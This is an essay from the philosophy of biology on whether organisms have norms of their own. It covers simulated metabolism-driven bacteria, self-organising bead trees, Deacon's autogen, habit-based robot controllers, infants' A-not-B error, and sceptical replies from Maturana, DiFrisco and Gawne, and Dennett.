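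If such bacteria evolved, selection would have to get the direction of the link right, but it would have to shape much less than in a bacterium with fixed sensors. One correct link would be enough to handle many foods and poisons, including new ones, whereas selection has to match fixed receptors to each of them separately. The bacterium's present metabolism would determine where it goes, even though past selection would explain why the link exists.

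### Bacteria that monitor their own energy

Real bacteria do use information about their metabolism. *Characterization of CetA and CetB, a bipartite energy taxis system* describes energy taxis, in which a bacterium's receptors monitor the processes that supply the cell with energy, and gives two examples of such receptors in *E. coli*. Aer senses changes in the electron transport system, a chain of reactions that releases energy from food. Tsr detects the amino acid serine, but also senses changes in the proton motive force, which stores energy as a difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane.

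The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* provides the best evidence that metabolism steers movement. Egbert and colleagues report that when experimenters blocked its ability to metabolise one attractant, it was no longer attracted to that chemical but remained attracted to others. It also ignored chemicals that resembled its foods but that it couldn't metabolise. When another usable food was present, it wasn't attracted to any of the chemicals in the study. The blocking experiment is close to Egbert's test because it changes what the bacterium can use without changing the chemical outside.

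*Aer Receptors Influence the Pseudomonas chlororaphis PCL1606 Lifestyle* reports that this bacterium moved strongly towards air, and much less so when either or both of two *aer* genes were inactive. The bacterium therefore needs the receptors for its full response, but this doesn't show that it would change direction if air stopped being useful to it.

Even *E. coli* doesn't completely fit Adler's account. Adler found that it wasn't attracted to glycerol, which it can digest, but later researchers observed attraction at similar concentrations. Energy taxis in *E. coli* is still metabolism-dependent rather than metabolism-based, because a dedicated protein does the sensing. According to *Sensing the Reducing Power to Determine the Cell Fate*, energy taxis and ordinary chemotaxis control the flagella through the same two signalling proteins, CheA and CheY.

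Metabolism may also affect movement more directly. Fumarate, a chemical that cells make as they break down food, acts on the switch of the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, which is the same link as in the model. *E. coli* can also perform some chemotaxis without most of its usual signalling pathway. Egbert and colleagues suggested that fumarate might be steering the bacteria in such cases, but noted that no one had yet tested this.

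### Sensing the metabolism isn't enough

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested whether a cell follows its norms best when it responds only to its own condition. The simulated metabolism was almost identical to the one in the 2014 model, but the cell also dies by bursting if its A gets too high, so more food is no longer always better.

Egbert compared four rules for changing F, after searching for the settings that let each rule work as well as possible:

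| The cell responds to | What it does | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Keeps F near a fixed target | A cell with little A needs more food than the target allows, so it starves |
| Amount of A | Raises F when A is low and lowers it when A is high | F may have risen so far by the time A recovers that the cell bursts |
| Change in A | Raises F when A is falling and lowers it when A is rising | The cell may settle close to death, where a small disturbance could kill it |
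| Change in A when A is low, food when A is high | Switches gradually between the two | It survives from the most starting states of the four |

The rule based only on food, which takes no input from the metabolism, let the cell survive from more starting states than the rule based on the amount of A. Egbert warns that the ranking might differ in other models. But a cell's need depends on both its A and its F, so a rule that uses only one of them will fail in some situations that the cell could have survived. Responding to the *change* in A works better because that change depends on both.

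Receptors that sense food outside the cell also let a bacterium detect traces too small to affect its metabolism and follow them to a larger supply. Its metabolism then shows whether the food is doing it any good. Egbert suggests that this may help explain why some bacteria seem to use both.

So following a norm well is different from following it because it is one's own. A mechanism that is blind to the cell's condition can do better than one that responds to it, but the blind mechanism can't adjust when the cell's needs change. The criterion of present guidance concerns this ability to adjust.

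### A tree of metal beads

A system can move towards better conditions without being a cell. *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure* describes an experiment in which metal beads 4 millimetres across lie in a dish of oil. An electrode about 5 centimetres above the oil supplies 15 to 30 kilovolts, and a metal ring in the oil connects to ground. Charge collects on the beads and draws them to the ring, and they join into branching chains.

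In one run with 60 millilitres of oil at 26 kilovolts, the tree formed between 40 and 45 seconds after the start. Entropy production, which measures how fast the system turns usable energy into waste heat, rose sharply at the same time. *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures* calculates it as:

- entropy production = voltage × current ÷ temperature

The experimenters hold the voltage and temperature constant, so a jump in entropy production just means more current is flowing. The tree gives the charge an easier path to the ring.

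Once formed, the tree behaves in lifelike ways. If someone breaks it, it reconnects. It moves towards sources of charge, changes shape to get round obstacles, and sweeps back and forth over the oil. It keeps sweeping because charge builds up on the surface and the tree drains it. *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* calls this behaviour "foraging" and the system a "missing link" between organisms and simpler dissipative structures, which are patterns that last only while energy flows through them.

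Some researchers explain the tree's behaviour by the principle of maximum entropy production, which holds that a system kept away from equilibrium tends towards states that dissipate energy faster. On this view, the tree moves towards greater entropy production, which usually also keeps it intact. An observer who didn't know about the voltage might think the tree was trying to survive.

The tree responds to present differences, as the criterion of present guidance requires. It's less clear that these are differences in what is good *for the tree*. The experimenters set the voltage, the size of the dish and the thickness of the oil. Other conditions, such as the pattern of charge on the oil, both affect the tree and depend on what it does. The more its movements depend on these conditions, the stronger the case that it steers itself. But the tree doesn't make its beads or maintain a boundary,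 so it's hard to say what individual would be steering.

Dissipating energy quickly and staying in existence also happen to go together in this dish, but they don't always in organisms. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami point out in *Making mind matter with irruption theory* that a living thing that always used up its energy as fast as possible would soon reach equilibrium with its surroundings, which means death. A hibernating animal survives the winter by using energy more slowly. On this explanation, a bead tree has no way to slow its dissipation when that would help it last.

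The principle is also in dispute. Froese and colleagues cite numerical work in which some systems with several possible steady states favour the one that produces the most entropy, but they also cite counterexamples. They add that nobody has settled how to choose the boundary of the system whose entropy production is supposed to be maximal.

An experiment with nanotubes in a fluid shows why the boundary matters. *Self-Assembled Wiggling Nano-Structures and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* reports that the nanotubes arranged themselves so that the fluid dissipated energy at close to the maximum rate. But the circuit also contained a resistor, and fluid and resistor together never reached their maximum. Simple figures show how this can happen. Suppose a 10-volt supply drives current through a 1-ohm resistor and then through the fluid:

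| Resistance of the fluid | Current | Power lost in the fluid | Power lost in the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ohm | 5 amps | 25 watts | 50 watts |
| 0.25 ohms | 8 amps | 16 watts | 80 watts |

The fluid dissipates most when its resistance matches the resistor's, while the whole circuit dissipates most when the fluid has no resistance. So whether the system maximises entropy production depends on where we draw its boundary. Anyone who uses maximum entropy production to explain what a system is aiming at needs a reason for the boundary that doesn't depend on the result.

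*Foraging Dynamics and Entropy Production in a Simulated Proto-Cell* (De Bari, Kondepudi and Dixon, 2022) simulates a swimmer that collects resources, which drive a network of reactions inside it. The swimmer is closer to an organism than the bead tree is, because these reactions give it something like a metabolism.

### The autogen

Terrence Deacon's hypothetical autogen, which would be simpler than a virus, starts from the individual that the bead tree lacks. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, describe how it would work:

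1. One catalyst helps to make a second catalyst from raw material in the surroundings.
2. The second catalyst helps to make more of the first and also produces a by-product.
3. Molecules of the by-product fit together into a shell, as the proteins around a virus do.
4. The shell tends to form where the catalysts are most active, so it encloses some of them, and the reactions stop.
5. If something breaks the shell where raw material is plentiful, the reactions start again and produce more catalysts and a new shell.

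Each process would end if it ran alone, because the catalysts would use up their raw material and drift apart, and the growing shell would use up the molecules it needs. When the processes run together, the catalysts supply molecules for the shell, and the shell keeps the catalysts close together. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this mutual dependence a hologenic constraint, meaning one that creates a whole.

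They call a process terminal if it runs down, as a hurricane does when it uses up the energy differences that drive it. A process with a target does work against a terminal tendency, as people do when they put on a coat to slow heat loss. They argue that the autogen has a target because it rebuilds the arrangement that keeps its catalysts from drifting apart. In their view, its target is its own persistence, and this makes it normative.

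The autogen doesn't have the blind cell's dissociation problem, because the catalysts whose drifting apart is bad for it also drive its repair. But it does very little. García-Valdecasas and Deacon acknowledge that it isn't constantly active and doesn't initiate action to change its surroundings. A closed autogen can't look for a place with plenty of raw material, and if it breaks in a poor one, its molecules may scatter. It can rebuild itself or fail to, but it can't move gradually towards better conditions.

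Froese and colleagues similarly object that the autogen tends towards no energy flow at all, whereas the bead tree, under the principle of maximum entropy production, tends towards the greatest possible flow. Organisms need to both speed up and slow down. Deacon kept the model simple by leaving out the ability to initiate behaviour, so this may be a limit of the example rather than of the idea behind it.

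The reason the autogen has the right constraints seems to be that, among many combinations of molecules, those that could rebuild themselves would last and become more common. As with the metabolism-based bacterium, history explains how the right link arose. The link can still work now, but someone who requires the system to respond to a *range* of better and worse conditions will want more than repair after damage.

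Froese and colleagues have a deeper objection, which is close to Barham's ground problem of how a norm can influence events. They propose that behaviour with an end must differ from behaviour without one in some way that is measurable in principle. They add that this difference can't rest on physical processes that already have a sufficient explanation of their own. The autogen fails this test because its chemistry explains everything it does. Their alternative, irruption theory, predicts that purposes show up as extra unpredictability in an organism's physiology, though they describe its application to thermodynamics as speculative.

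It seems too much to require that an end make a difference beyond what physical processes can sufficiently explain, because then no chemical account could succeed, however lifelike the system. A bacterium steered by its metabolism already differs measurably from one steered by a fixed receptor, because only the first changes direction when its needs change. Froese and colleagues could reply that chemistry fully explains this difference too. But we should expect that if norms are virtual, and it doesn't make the difference any less real.

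### Proxies for value

The philosophers who proposed the criterion of present guidance suggest that an organism could meet it without detecting its whole normative field. It could follow a simpler gradient that usually changes in the same direction as what is good for it. Food concentration is such a proxy in the 2014 model, and entropy production might be one in the dish of beads.

They attach a condition, because otherwise the blind cell would qualify. The tendency to follow the gradient must belong to the processes that keep the individual going, and variables that are part of those processes must direct it. The food gradient in the 2014 model fails this condition, since Barandiaran and Egbert added the swimming separately and the metabolism has no effect on it. The bead tree has the gradient but may not be an individual, while the autogen is more plausibly an individual but has no gradient.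 The metabolism-based bacterium comes closest to meeting the condition, because its catalyst both maintains the metabolism and controls the swimming.

Proxies also leave room for error, which any norm requires. In Egbert's model of a cell that can burst, food is a good proxy for what the cell needs when it is starving and a bad one when it has had enough. If the cell keeps following food even then, we can identify the error as a mismatch between the proxy and the cell's need. An internal proxy can fail in the same way. The rule that responds to the amount of A keeps increasing the food until A recovers, by which time the cell may have too much.

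The condition does not settle who or what connects the proxy to the behaviour in the right direction. In the metabolism-based bacterium, the modellers made that connection. Small oil droplets that swim by chemistry suggest that physics can sometimes make it instead. Egbert describes an experiment with a droplet of nitrobenzene containing oleic anhydride, in alkaline water. A reaction at the droplet's surface makes molecules that change the surface tension. When the reaction runs faster on one side, the surface flows away from that side, which pushes the droplet towards it. Because the reaction runs faster in more alkaline water, the droplet moves towards such water, and the reaction speeds up further.

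The reaction changes the surface tension, which makes the surface flow, and the flow carries the reaction to conditions that favour it, so nobody had to choose the direction of this link. Egbert built a computer model to examine how such a droplet's behaviour adapts when its ideal conditions change. The same test distinguishes metabolism-based bacteria from blind ones.

However, the droplet is a weak example of an individual. Egbert points out that oil in water holds together passively, as a rock does. So if the behaviour preserves anything, it is the combination of reaction, flow and movement, which would stop without a supply of energy and material, rather than the droplet itself. The droplet in the experiment carries its oleic anhydride with it, so moving to where the reaction runs fastest should also use up this supply sooner. The speed of the reaction can therefore be a poor proxy for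 how long the process will last, even though it is a good proxy for how well the process is running now.

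## Is staying alive the only norm?

The oil droplet can run fast now without lasting long. On accounts that ground norms in self-maintenance, only lasting matters, and this looks wrong for many organisms. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and soon dies. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves part of its abdomen behind, which kills it. Young goats leap about on rocks when they are neither hungry nor in danger, and sometimes they fall. Many people smoke, and a smoker may feel that dinner isn't complete without a cigarette. If survival is the only norm, the salmon and the bee are failing even though they seem to be doing what salmon and bees do, the goats' play is at best pointless, and no norm corresponds to the smoker's feeling about dinner.

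A selected-effects theorist can easily explain what the salmon's spawning and the bee's stinging are for, because these traits helped the animals' relatives to leave descendants. But this doesn't show whether spawning and stinging are good for the animal. Christensen and Bickhard count a species as a self-maintaining system, so they could say that spawning helps to maintain the species. That norm would belong to the species, though, and the salmon would still be violating its own norm of staying alive.

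### A norm that only forbids

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, the philosopher Nathaniel Barrett extends this worry to enactive theory in general, which treats the mind as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. Varela, Di Paolo and Barandiaran all belong to this tradition. Barrett traces the problem to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. They rejected the idea that evolution finds the best solution to a problem set by the environment. They argued that an organism only has to be good enough to survive, and that there are many ways to do that. This protects the organism's autonomy, since nothing outside it determines how it should live, but the resulting norms only rule things out.

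Barrett concludes that such norms can't rank the states in which an organism survives. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell, for example, the cell settles at A ≈ 7.6 with food at F = 1.4 and at about 12.2 with F = 2. The normative field is zero in both states, so it doesn't rank one above the other.

This charge is slightly too strong. The better-fed cell can lose more of its A in an accident and still recover, so someone who counts a margin of safety as part of doing well can rank the two cells. But a goat in a padded stall is safer than a goat on a cliff, and it is hard to believe that safety alone makes its life better.

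Barrett also argues that a system with only these norms aims to restore what it had, never to create a new version of itself, though the restored version sometimes happens to be better. Suppose someone's car breaks down, so she starts walking to work and gets fitter. She wanted only to get to work, and the fitness was luck. Barrett calls this "proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change". In Barrett's view, Di Paolo's own definition of behaviour makes the problem worse, because it seems to imply that whatever an animal does while nothing threatens it, including the goats' play, isn't really behaviour.

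Adding positive norms isn't an easy fix. If there were a best way for an organism to live, something would have to determine it, which seems to bring back the outside standard that *The Embodied Mind* rejected.

Froese (2023) reports similar worries in *Irruption Theory* about concern for others and about life's tendency to go beyond itself. Even if each new way of life brings new norms, something must first motivate the behaviour that leads to it, and self-production doesn't seem to be enough. Froese mentions that a maximising principle, such as maximum entropy production, could possibly be added. But the principle is disputed, and it would have to explain why a child takes up the violin instead of something that burns more energy.

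### Habits that keep themselves going

One reply to Barrett is that organisms maintain more than their metabolism. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a trail across grass. People walk where the grass is thin, and their feet keep it thin, so more people walk there. Similarly, a habit is a pattern of sensing and moving that strengthens whatever produces it, whether in the brain, the body or the surroundings.

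To study this, they built a controller for a simulated robot and called it an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. Suppose the robot has one light sensor and one motor. Its state at any moment is a point on a plane, with the sensor's reading on one axis and the motor's on the other, and its behaviour is a path across the plane. As the robot moves, the controller stores a series of nodes, each with three parts:

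- a position, which is the state the robot was in;
- a velocity, which is how that state was changing;
- a weight, which affects how much influence the node has.

When the robot returns to a similar state, these nodes make its motor change much as it did before. The more often and the more recently the robot has followed a path, the more likely it is to do so again.

The controller acts only on the motor. The sensor's reading depends on where the robot is and what surrounds it, so a path repeats only if the earlier movements bring back the earlier sensations. Egbert and Barandiaran found that, under some conditions, self-sustaining patterns formed across the controller, the body and the environment. In this model, repetition alone strengthens an action, without any reward, so a useless habit can last as well as a useful one. Many earlier models of habit instead strengthened an action when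 it had good results, by a measure that the modeller specified separately.

A habit therefore has conditions of existence, much as a cell does. If someone moves the light, the old movements may no longer bring back the old readings, and the habit may give way to another. These conditions have nothing to do with survival, since the robot has no metabolism. They could also make some ways of living better than others that are equally safe. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* points out that several ways of reaching a goal may work equally well, and that people prefer some because they are habitual and comfortable. The conditions also partly explain smoking, since the cigarette after dinner maintains a habit even though it does not help keep the smoker alive.

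But the trail maintains itself in the same way, and nobody thinks it is bad for the trail when the grass grows back. The candle flame raises the same problem, and calling the conditions "norms" doesn't solve it. Unlike a trail, some patterns in such a robot may adapt to changed surroundings in ways that help them last. Even so, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) concede in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that a single habit is more like a parasite than a proper subject. In their view, normativity in the full sense requires a web of habits that depend on one another, as the processes in a cell do.

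Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, illustrate this dependence with bouncing a basketball. The player pushes the ball down, gets ready for it to come back, and receives it. Each part has to leave the body and the ball where the next part can begin. A push that sends the ball sideways is bad because it sets up the next part poorly, but the player may still stretch and save the bounce. She can therefore violate this norm and continue the activity, whereas a cell that bursts cannot continue living.

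Woolford and Egbert gave a robot a controller that works on this principle. The robot tries random movements and repeats old ones, and the controller strengthens the movements that support a network of such parts and weakens those that don't. A single robot learned to discriminate between objects without needing a score for success. This partly solves the dissociation problem, because what the network needs also shapes what the robot does. However, Woolford and Egbert supplied the network the robot had to maintain, so part of the standard still came from them.

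### Goals as passing constraints

A web of habits explains why someone does the usual thing but not how she can pursue a goal by unusual means, so Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as separate from habits.

An attractor is a state towards which a system tends from a range of starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. If goals were just attractors, nobody could ever fail, because wherever a system ended up would count as its goal. Since every living thing ends up dead, death would be the goal of every living thing. Unlike attractors, goals also go away once we have reached them.

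Barandiaran and Rama propose that a goal is a temporary attractor that changes when the agent reaches it. They picture a ball rolling on an elastic sheet that sags under its weight, so the ball's path alters the slopes that guide it. Agency consists in shaping the sheet rather than rolling on it, and this includes keeping a hollow in place long enough for the ball to get there despite bumps. They call goals second-order constraints because habits already constrain how someone moves, and a goal constrains how she combines those habits.

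Goals also depend on other goals. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest needs both, but can look for the drink in several places, and tries the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café. If the café had none either, that goal would fail, and the guest would need another way to achieve the goal behind it, such as feeling at ease with the other guests. The top goal in this network is to maintain the whole web of habits that makes up the guest's identity.

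For behaviour to be goal-directed, Barandiaran and Rama require the goal to matter at every stage:

- **At the start**, the goal must shape the action. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note wasn't walking in order to find it, but she does bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Along the way**, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances, and to change methods if something blocks the first one.
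- **At the end**, the outcome must make a difference. After a success, the agent moves on. After a failure, she tries again, adjusts what she did, tries something else, or gives up and turns to another goal that makes sense given the rest of her life.

A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme doesn't meet the last condition, because finishing a wash doesn't change what it does next.

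On this account, error is a failure of coordination. When you open a fridge, opening your hand presupposes that your arm has reached the handle, and moving your arm presupposes that your legs are holding you up. An error occurs when one part doesn't provide what another presupposes, or when the parts together don't serve the goal.

### The infant who searches in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An adult hides a toy at place A, and an infant between 8 and 12 months old finds it. They repeat this at least three times. Then the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches, but a few seconds later the infant still searches at A.

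The infant doesn't seem to have simply forgotten the toy. Infants don't reliably make the error when they only have to look for the toy without reaching for it. They do better if they search standing up after sitting for the earlier trials, and worse if they have found the toy at A more often. In one experiment, infants who had learned to go left to A moved to the other side of the table, where B was on their left. They went left again and found the toy, so they seem to have been repeating a movement rather than returning to a place.

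Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who held that the processes behind a correct reach also produce the error. The infant's motor memory from the earlier trials favours A, while the short-term memory of seeing the adult hide the toy favours B. If the motor memory is stronger, the infant may look towards B while moving towards A. The evidence that this is failed pursuit of a goal, and not mere repetition, is uneven:

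| Requirement | Evidence from infants |
|---|---|
| Correcting for disturbances | Infants change course when experimenters move the target |
| Changing methods | Barandiaran and Rama found no A-not-B study with obstacles, but infants do find other ways past slopes and stairs |
| Responding to failure | Infants look at people more just after searching in the wrong place |
| Adjusting | The error usually lasts for 5 to 7 trials, and then infants search at B |

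We still need to know why searching at A is an *error*. By the habit's own norm it is a success, because each reach towards A makes the next one more likely. It is an error only if the infant's goal is to get the toy. An infant who looks at an adult afterwards has noticed something, but could be surprised by an empty box without having failed at anything. It would be stronger evidence of an error if infants who found A empty went straight to B before the adult hid the toy again. Barandiaran and Rama were surprised to find little published evidence on this. Some experimenters told them that infants do sometimes go straight to B, and experimenters could easily find out how often by leaving the camera running.

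If the infant has this goal, the account gives Barrett some of what he wanted. The goal of getting the toy requires an action instead of merely forbidding one, and it applies even when the infant's life isn't at stake. But the highest goal is still to maintain something, the web of habits, and losing track of one toy hardly threatens that. Barandiaran and Rama say that failures leave traces that could ultimately endanger an agent's identity. That is plausible for someone who fails at her life's work, but less so for an infant who loses track of a toy.

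The error may even be useful. Barandiaran and Rama cite research suggesting that infants need to go through a stage of repeating themselves like this before they can behave flexibly. Searching at A would then meet a norm of development even though it fails the norm of getting the toy.

### When norms conflict

Some enactive theorists accept that one organism is subject to several kinds of norm. García and Arandia (2022), in *Enactive and simondonian reflections on mental disorders*, distinguish organic, sensorimotor and interpersonal sides of life. They argue that a cell in a body, an animal's metabolism, its habits and people's ways of relating to one another may each be partly autonomous and have their own norms, while still depending on the others.

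People can create such norms together without intending to. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they sometimes keep stepping to the same side, and each attempt to get past prolongs an interaction that both want to end. *Levels and Norm-Development* describes how a shared pattern like this can conflict with the norms of the people in it and permanently change those norms.

This makes better sense of the smoker, whose habit and lungs have different norms. It may also help explain self-sacrifice. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child violates the norms of his metabolism, but he may be following those of a relationship that has shaped his life.

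This explanation risks becoming too easy. Whenever an organism does something that doesn't help it survive, a theorist can suppose another self-maintaining pattern and credit it with a norm. To show that the pattern is real, she would have to identify its parts, disrupt one and see whether the others weaken. Some cases would fail this test. For example, a Pacific salmon spawns in only one season and then dies, so it can't be spawning to keep up the habit.

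If several norms are real, we also need to know which should prevail when they conflict. Woolford and Egbert note that what is good for a web of habits can directly oppose what is good for the body. Survival doesn't take priority just because a habit can't outlast the person who has it. A concert depends on the electricity supply, but that doesn't make the electricity more valuable than the music. Giving survival priority would also make every self-sacrifice a mistake. Nor can we say that the strongest norm should win, because then the infant's reaching for A wouldn't be an error, since that habit is stronger at that moment.

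In psychiatry, people have to settle such conflicts in practice. García Otero and Barandiaran (2025), in *Varieties of normativity and mental health*, distinguish what constitutes a mental condition from what status it has, such as whether it counts as a disorder. They hold that relations between people help constitute the condition and that people negotiate its status. This seems reasonable for diagnoses, where the patient should have a say. But negotiation can't settle such conflicts for animals like salmon, and between people it can go badly when one side has more power. Critics also complain that enactive psychiatry has no way to criticise harmful social norms.

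*Enactive psychiatry and social integration* tries to assess social norms using Canguilhem's distinction between health and pathology. Canguilhem thought that a healthy organism can establish new norms when its circumstances change, whereas a sick one can live only within a narrow range of conditions. We could judge habits the same way. Smoking would be bad both because it shortens life and because the smoker can't sit through a film without thinking about the next cigarette. This is the most promising of these proposals, since it compares norms without assuming that survival always comes first. However, a concert pianist also gives up many other ways of living, and we don't usually think she is ill. Barandiaran and Rama leave for future work how agents deal with many partly conflicting constraints.

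### Norms from the making of an individual

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon offers a different answer to Barrett's complaint that these norms only conserve. He thought philosophers too often start with a finished individual and ask what keeps it the same, so he started instead with individuation, the process that forms individuals. One of his examples is a crystal growing in a supersaturated solution, which contains more dissolved material than it can stably hold. A small seed can start the crystal, which then grows at its surface until the solution settles. Simondon held that a living thing, unlike the crystal, never finishes forming. It always has some unresolved tension, which it deals with partly by changing itself.

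Enactive theorists describe metabolism as a tension of this kind. As Froese explains, an organism has to be open to its environment to get matter and energy, but also closed to it to remain distinct. A cell would dissolve without a membrane and starve if its membrane let nothing through. The organism can only partly satisfy each need, and it has to keep adjusting the balance. So it has no finished identity to restore, and changing is part of how it lives.

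This account seems to fit a growing animal better than one on which the animal tries to stay as it is. Play also becomes less puzzling if it is one way for a young animal to form new habits. And one norm wouldn't always have to override another when they conflict, since someone torn between two ways of living may develop a third. *Affectivity in mental disorders* (García, 2023) gives feelings a primordial role in this process. If so, unease could push a person to change before she has any particular goal, which would begin to answer Froese's question about what motivates a new way of life.

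But a solution that crystallises also resolves a tension, and this isn't good or bad for the crystal. We also need to distinguish good resolutions from bad ones. Someone torn between her work and her family might reduce the tension by changing her hours, leaving either of them, or drinking. Death would remove it completely. The natural reply is that a good resolution leaves the individual able to go on changing, which is close to Canguilhem's idea of health. This norm is much richer than "stay alive" because it isn't tied to any particular form of life, but it still requires something to continue. A salmon that dies after spawning stops changing altogether, and its offspring continue instead.

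## Do the norms belong to the organism or to its observer?

Two biologists can agree on every fact about a salmon that dies after spawning and still disagree about whether anything went wrong. One thinks that salmon are supposed to stay alive, and the other that they are supposed to leave offspring. A sceptic will suggest that neither can be right or wrong about this, because the standards come from the biologists and not from the salmon.

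### Purposeless machines

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, took this view of all living things. They argued that a machine has a purpose only when an observer places it in a wider context. We connect a pump's raising of water with people's need for water, but the pump's own organisation consists only of its parts and how they affect one another. They argued the same about functions. A beating heart makes blood move, but when we say that it beats *in order to* move blood, we add a suggestion of design.

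They also explained why purposes seem to explain things. Someone who says that an embryo grows a bud in order to make a wing is thinking of both the bud and the finished wing, but only the bud exists in the embryo at that point. Talk of purposes is therefore a quick way to lead a listener from one state to a later one. It works for any process with a predictable course, so we could equally say that the Moon moves in order to return to where it was a month ago.

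Maturana and Varela concluded that living things are "purposeless systems". In their view, even an embryo is a complete living system at every moment, not an unfinished adult, so a tadpole that never becomes a frog hasn't failed at anything.

They held that every change in a living system must be subordinate to maintaining its organisation, but only because the system would otherwise fall apart. This is a fact about which systems last, although the "must" can sound like a norm. As Hume argued, such a fact alone doesn't imply anything about what systems ought to do.

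### A circle has no direction

Varela later changed his mind, and many enactive theorists now hold that living things bring values into being. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, use Maturana's original theory to argue against this view. They mainly criticize Evan Thompson's argument, which starts from the loop between sensing and moving. A bacterium's swimming affects what it senses, which in turn affects how it swims. Thompson concludes that the bacterium has a perspective of its own, from which sucrose has value as food, although nothing in the molecule itself makes it food.

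Villalobos and Ward reply that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. Both sides agree that sensing and moving form a closed loop, so any starting point is one we choose. The part of the loop that runs through the water is a link like any other, so nothing about the loop makes the rest of it point towards the water. We see the bacterium as directed at its environment because we watch it from within that environment. In the same way, whether a train is approaching or moving away depends on where you stand.

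The bacterium's selectivity doesn't seem to explain the value either. It responds to sucrose and ignores many other chemicals, but nonliving things are selective too. A candle flame needs oxygen and can't use argon, and hot water extracts material from tea leaves but not from the bag. If neither a closed loop nor selectivity creates value, enactive theorists have to explain why the two together would. Villalobos and Ward don't claim to have shown that Maturana was right, and they allow that the enactive view might have some other justification.

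In Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, however, the norm comes from metabolism, which has a direction that the circle lacks. If the sugar runs out, the cell falls apart regardless of the observer's point of view, while the water around it stays much as it was. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, likewise object that autopoietic theory is too abstract and neglects the instability of living systems. But a direction isn't yet a norm, since a sceptic can still ask why falling apart is worse than persisting.

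### A concept without a research programme

The biologists' version of the sceptical case is more practical. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that goal-directed behaviour is something for biologists to explain, and that citing an organism's goals explains nothing.

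When a wound heals, signalling molecules trigger clotting, then inflammation, then the growth of new cells. Natural selection explains why this sequence usually closes the wound. Someone might add that the body has the goal of healing. An experimenter can block a signalling molecule and see what changes, but she can't remove the goal and leave everything else in place. Nor can she use the goal to predict when the process will go wrong and produce a tumour.

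It's also unclear how anyone could find out what the goal is. If a stem cell dies instead of turning into a specialised cell, we need a reason to say that it missed its goal rather than that dying was its goal. The goal can't simply be an attractor, because then most organisms would have the goal of staying close to the ground.

Our sense of what is good for an animal may not help either. Male antechinuses, small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and soon die. Males that researchers keep from mating live longer. Most people would call the mating self-destructive, but DiFrisco and Gawne say that only counting offspring can show whether it is adaptive, and that test relies on natural selection again.

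They also answer Canguilhem's argument that human norms would be inexplicable if simpler life had nothing like them. Birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, and saying that those dinosaurs could already fly a little doesn't help to explain flight.

Finally, DiFrisco and Gawne describe evidence that people see goals where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing or helping one another. In later experiments, people judged statements such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". Some who rejected such statements when they had time to think accepted them when given only about three seconds. This makes our impressions poor evidence that organisms have agency, though DiFrisco and Gawne acknowledge that it doesn't prove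 organisms lack it.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, thinks they have mistaken a phenomenon for a rival theory. Ice really melts, even though melting consists of molecules breaking their bonds. Natural selection gave animals eyes, but we still need optics and neuroscience to explain how they see. Selection may also explain why foxes chase hares without settling whether a tired fox with cubs to guard will chase a particular hare. Ball thinks a theory of agency would explain how animals set goals and choose between them.

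Ball adds that biologists speak of error correction when cells copy DNA, and that errors require a norm. This is less convincing, because a sceptic can define a copying error as a mismatch with the original strand, without saying that the copy ought to match. Ball also says that the film's viewers were right to detect goals and wrong only about whose they were, since the film-makers had planned the movements. But that rather helps the sceptic, because the triangles looked purposeful without having purposes of their own.

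DiFrisco and Gawne's objection works well against treating agency as an extra cause, but less well against norms that a theorist derives from a mechanism. Barandiaran and Egbert's model predicts exactly how fast the food level must rise to save a particular cell. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that some theorists define agency by how a cell maintains itself, but reply that these theorists could do the same research without using the word. One could say the same about "norm", since a biologist could publish the model's predictions without that word.

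The defenders don't yet have a research programme. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, the biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency is a physical outcome of natural processes and can be tested empirically. But according to the same essay, there is no proper theory of agency yet. Henry Potter, who co-wrote *Naturalising Agent Causation*, suggests developing measures of agency's different dimensions.

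### Speaking as if

One could also keep the language of goals without believing that organisms literally have them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances that we can take when we predict what something will do. Applied to a bacterium, they look like this:

- From the physical stance, we work out what its molecules will do.
- From the design stance, we assume that its parts will do what they are for, so its receptors will detect sugar.
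- From the intentional stance, we treat it as wanting sugar and predict that it will head for some.

Dennett justifies talk of goals by how well it predicts and explains behavior, and researchers have since formalized his intentional stance mathematically. On this view, we choose a stance partly for convenience, but convenience doesn't determine whether its predictions come true, because a bacterium that we treat as wanting sugar may still swim away from it.

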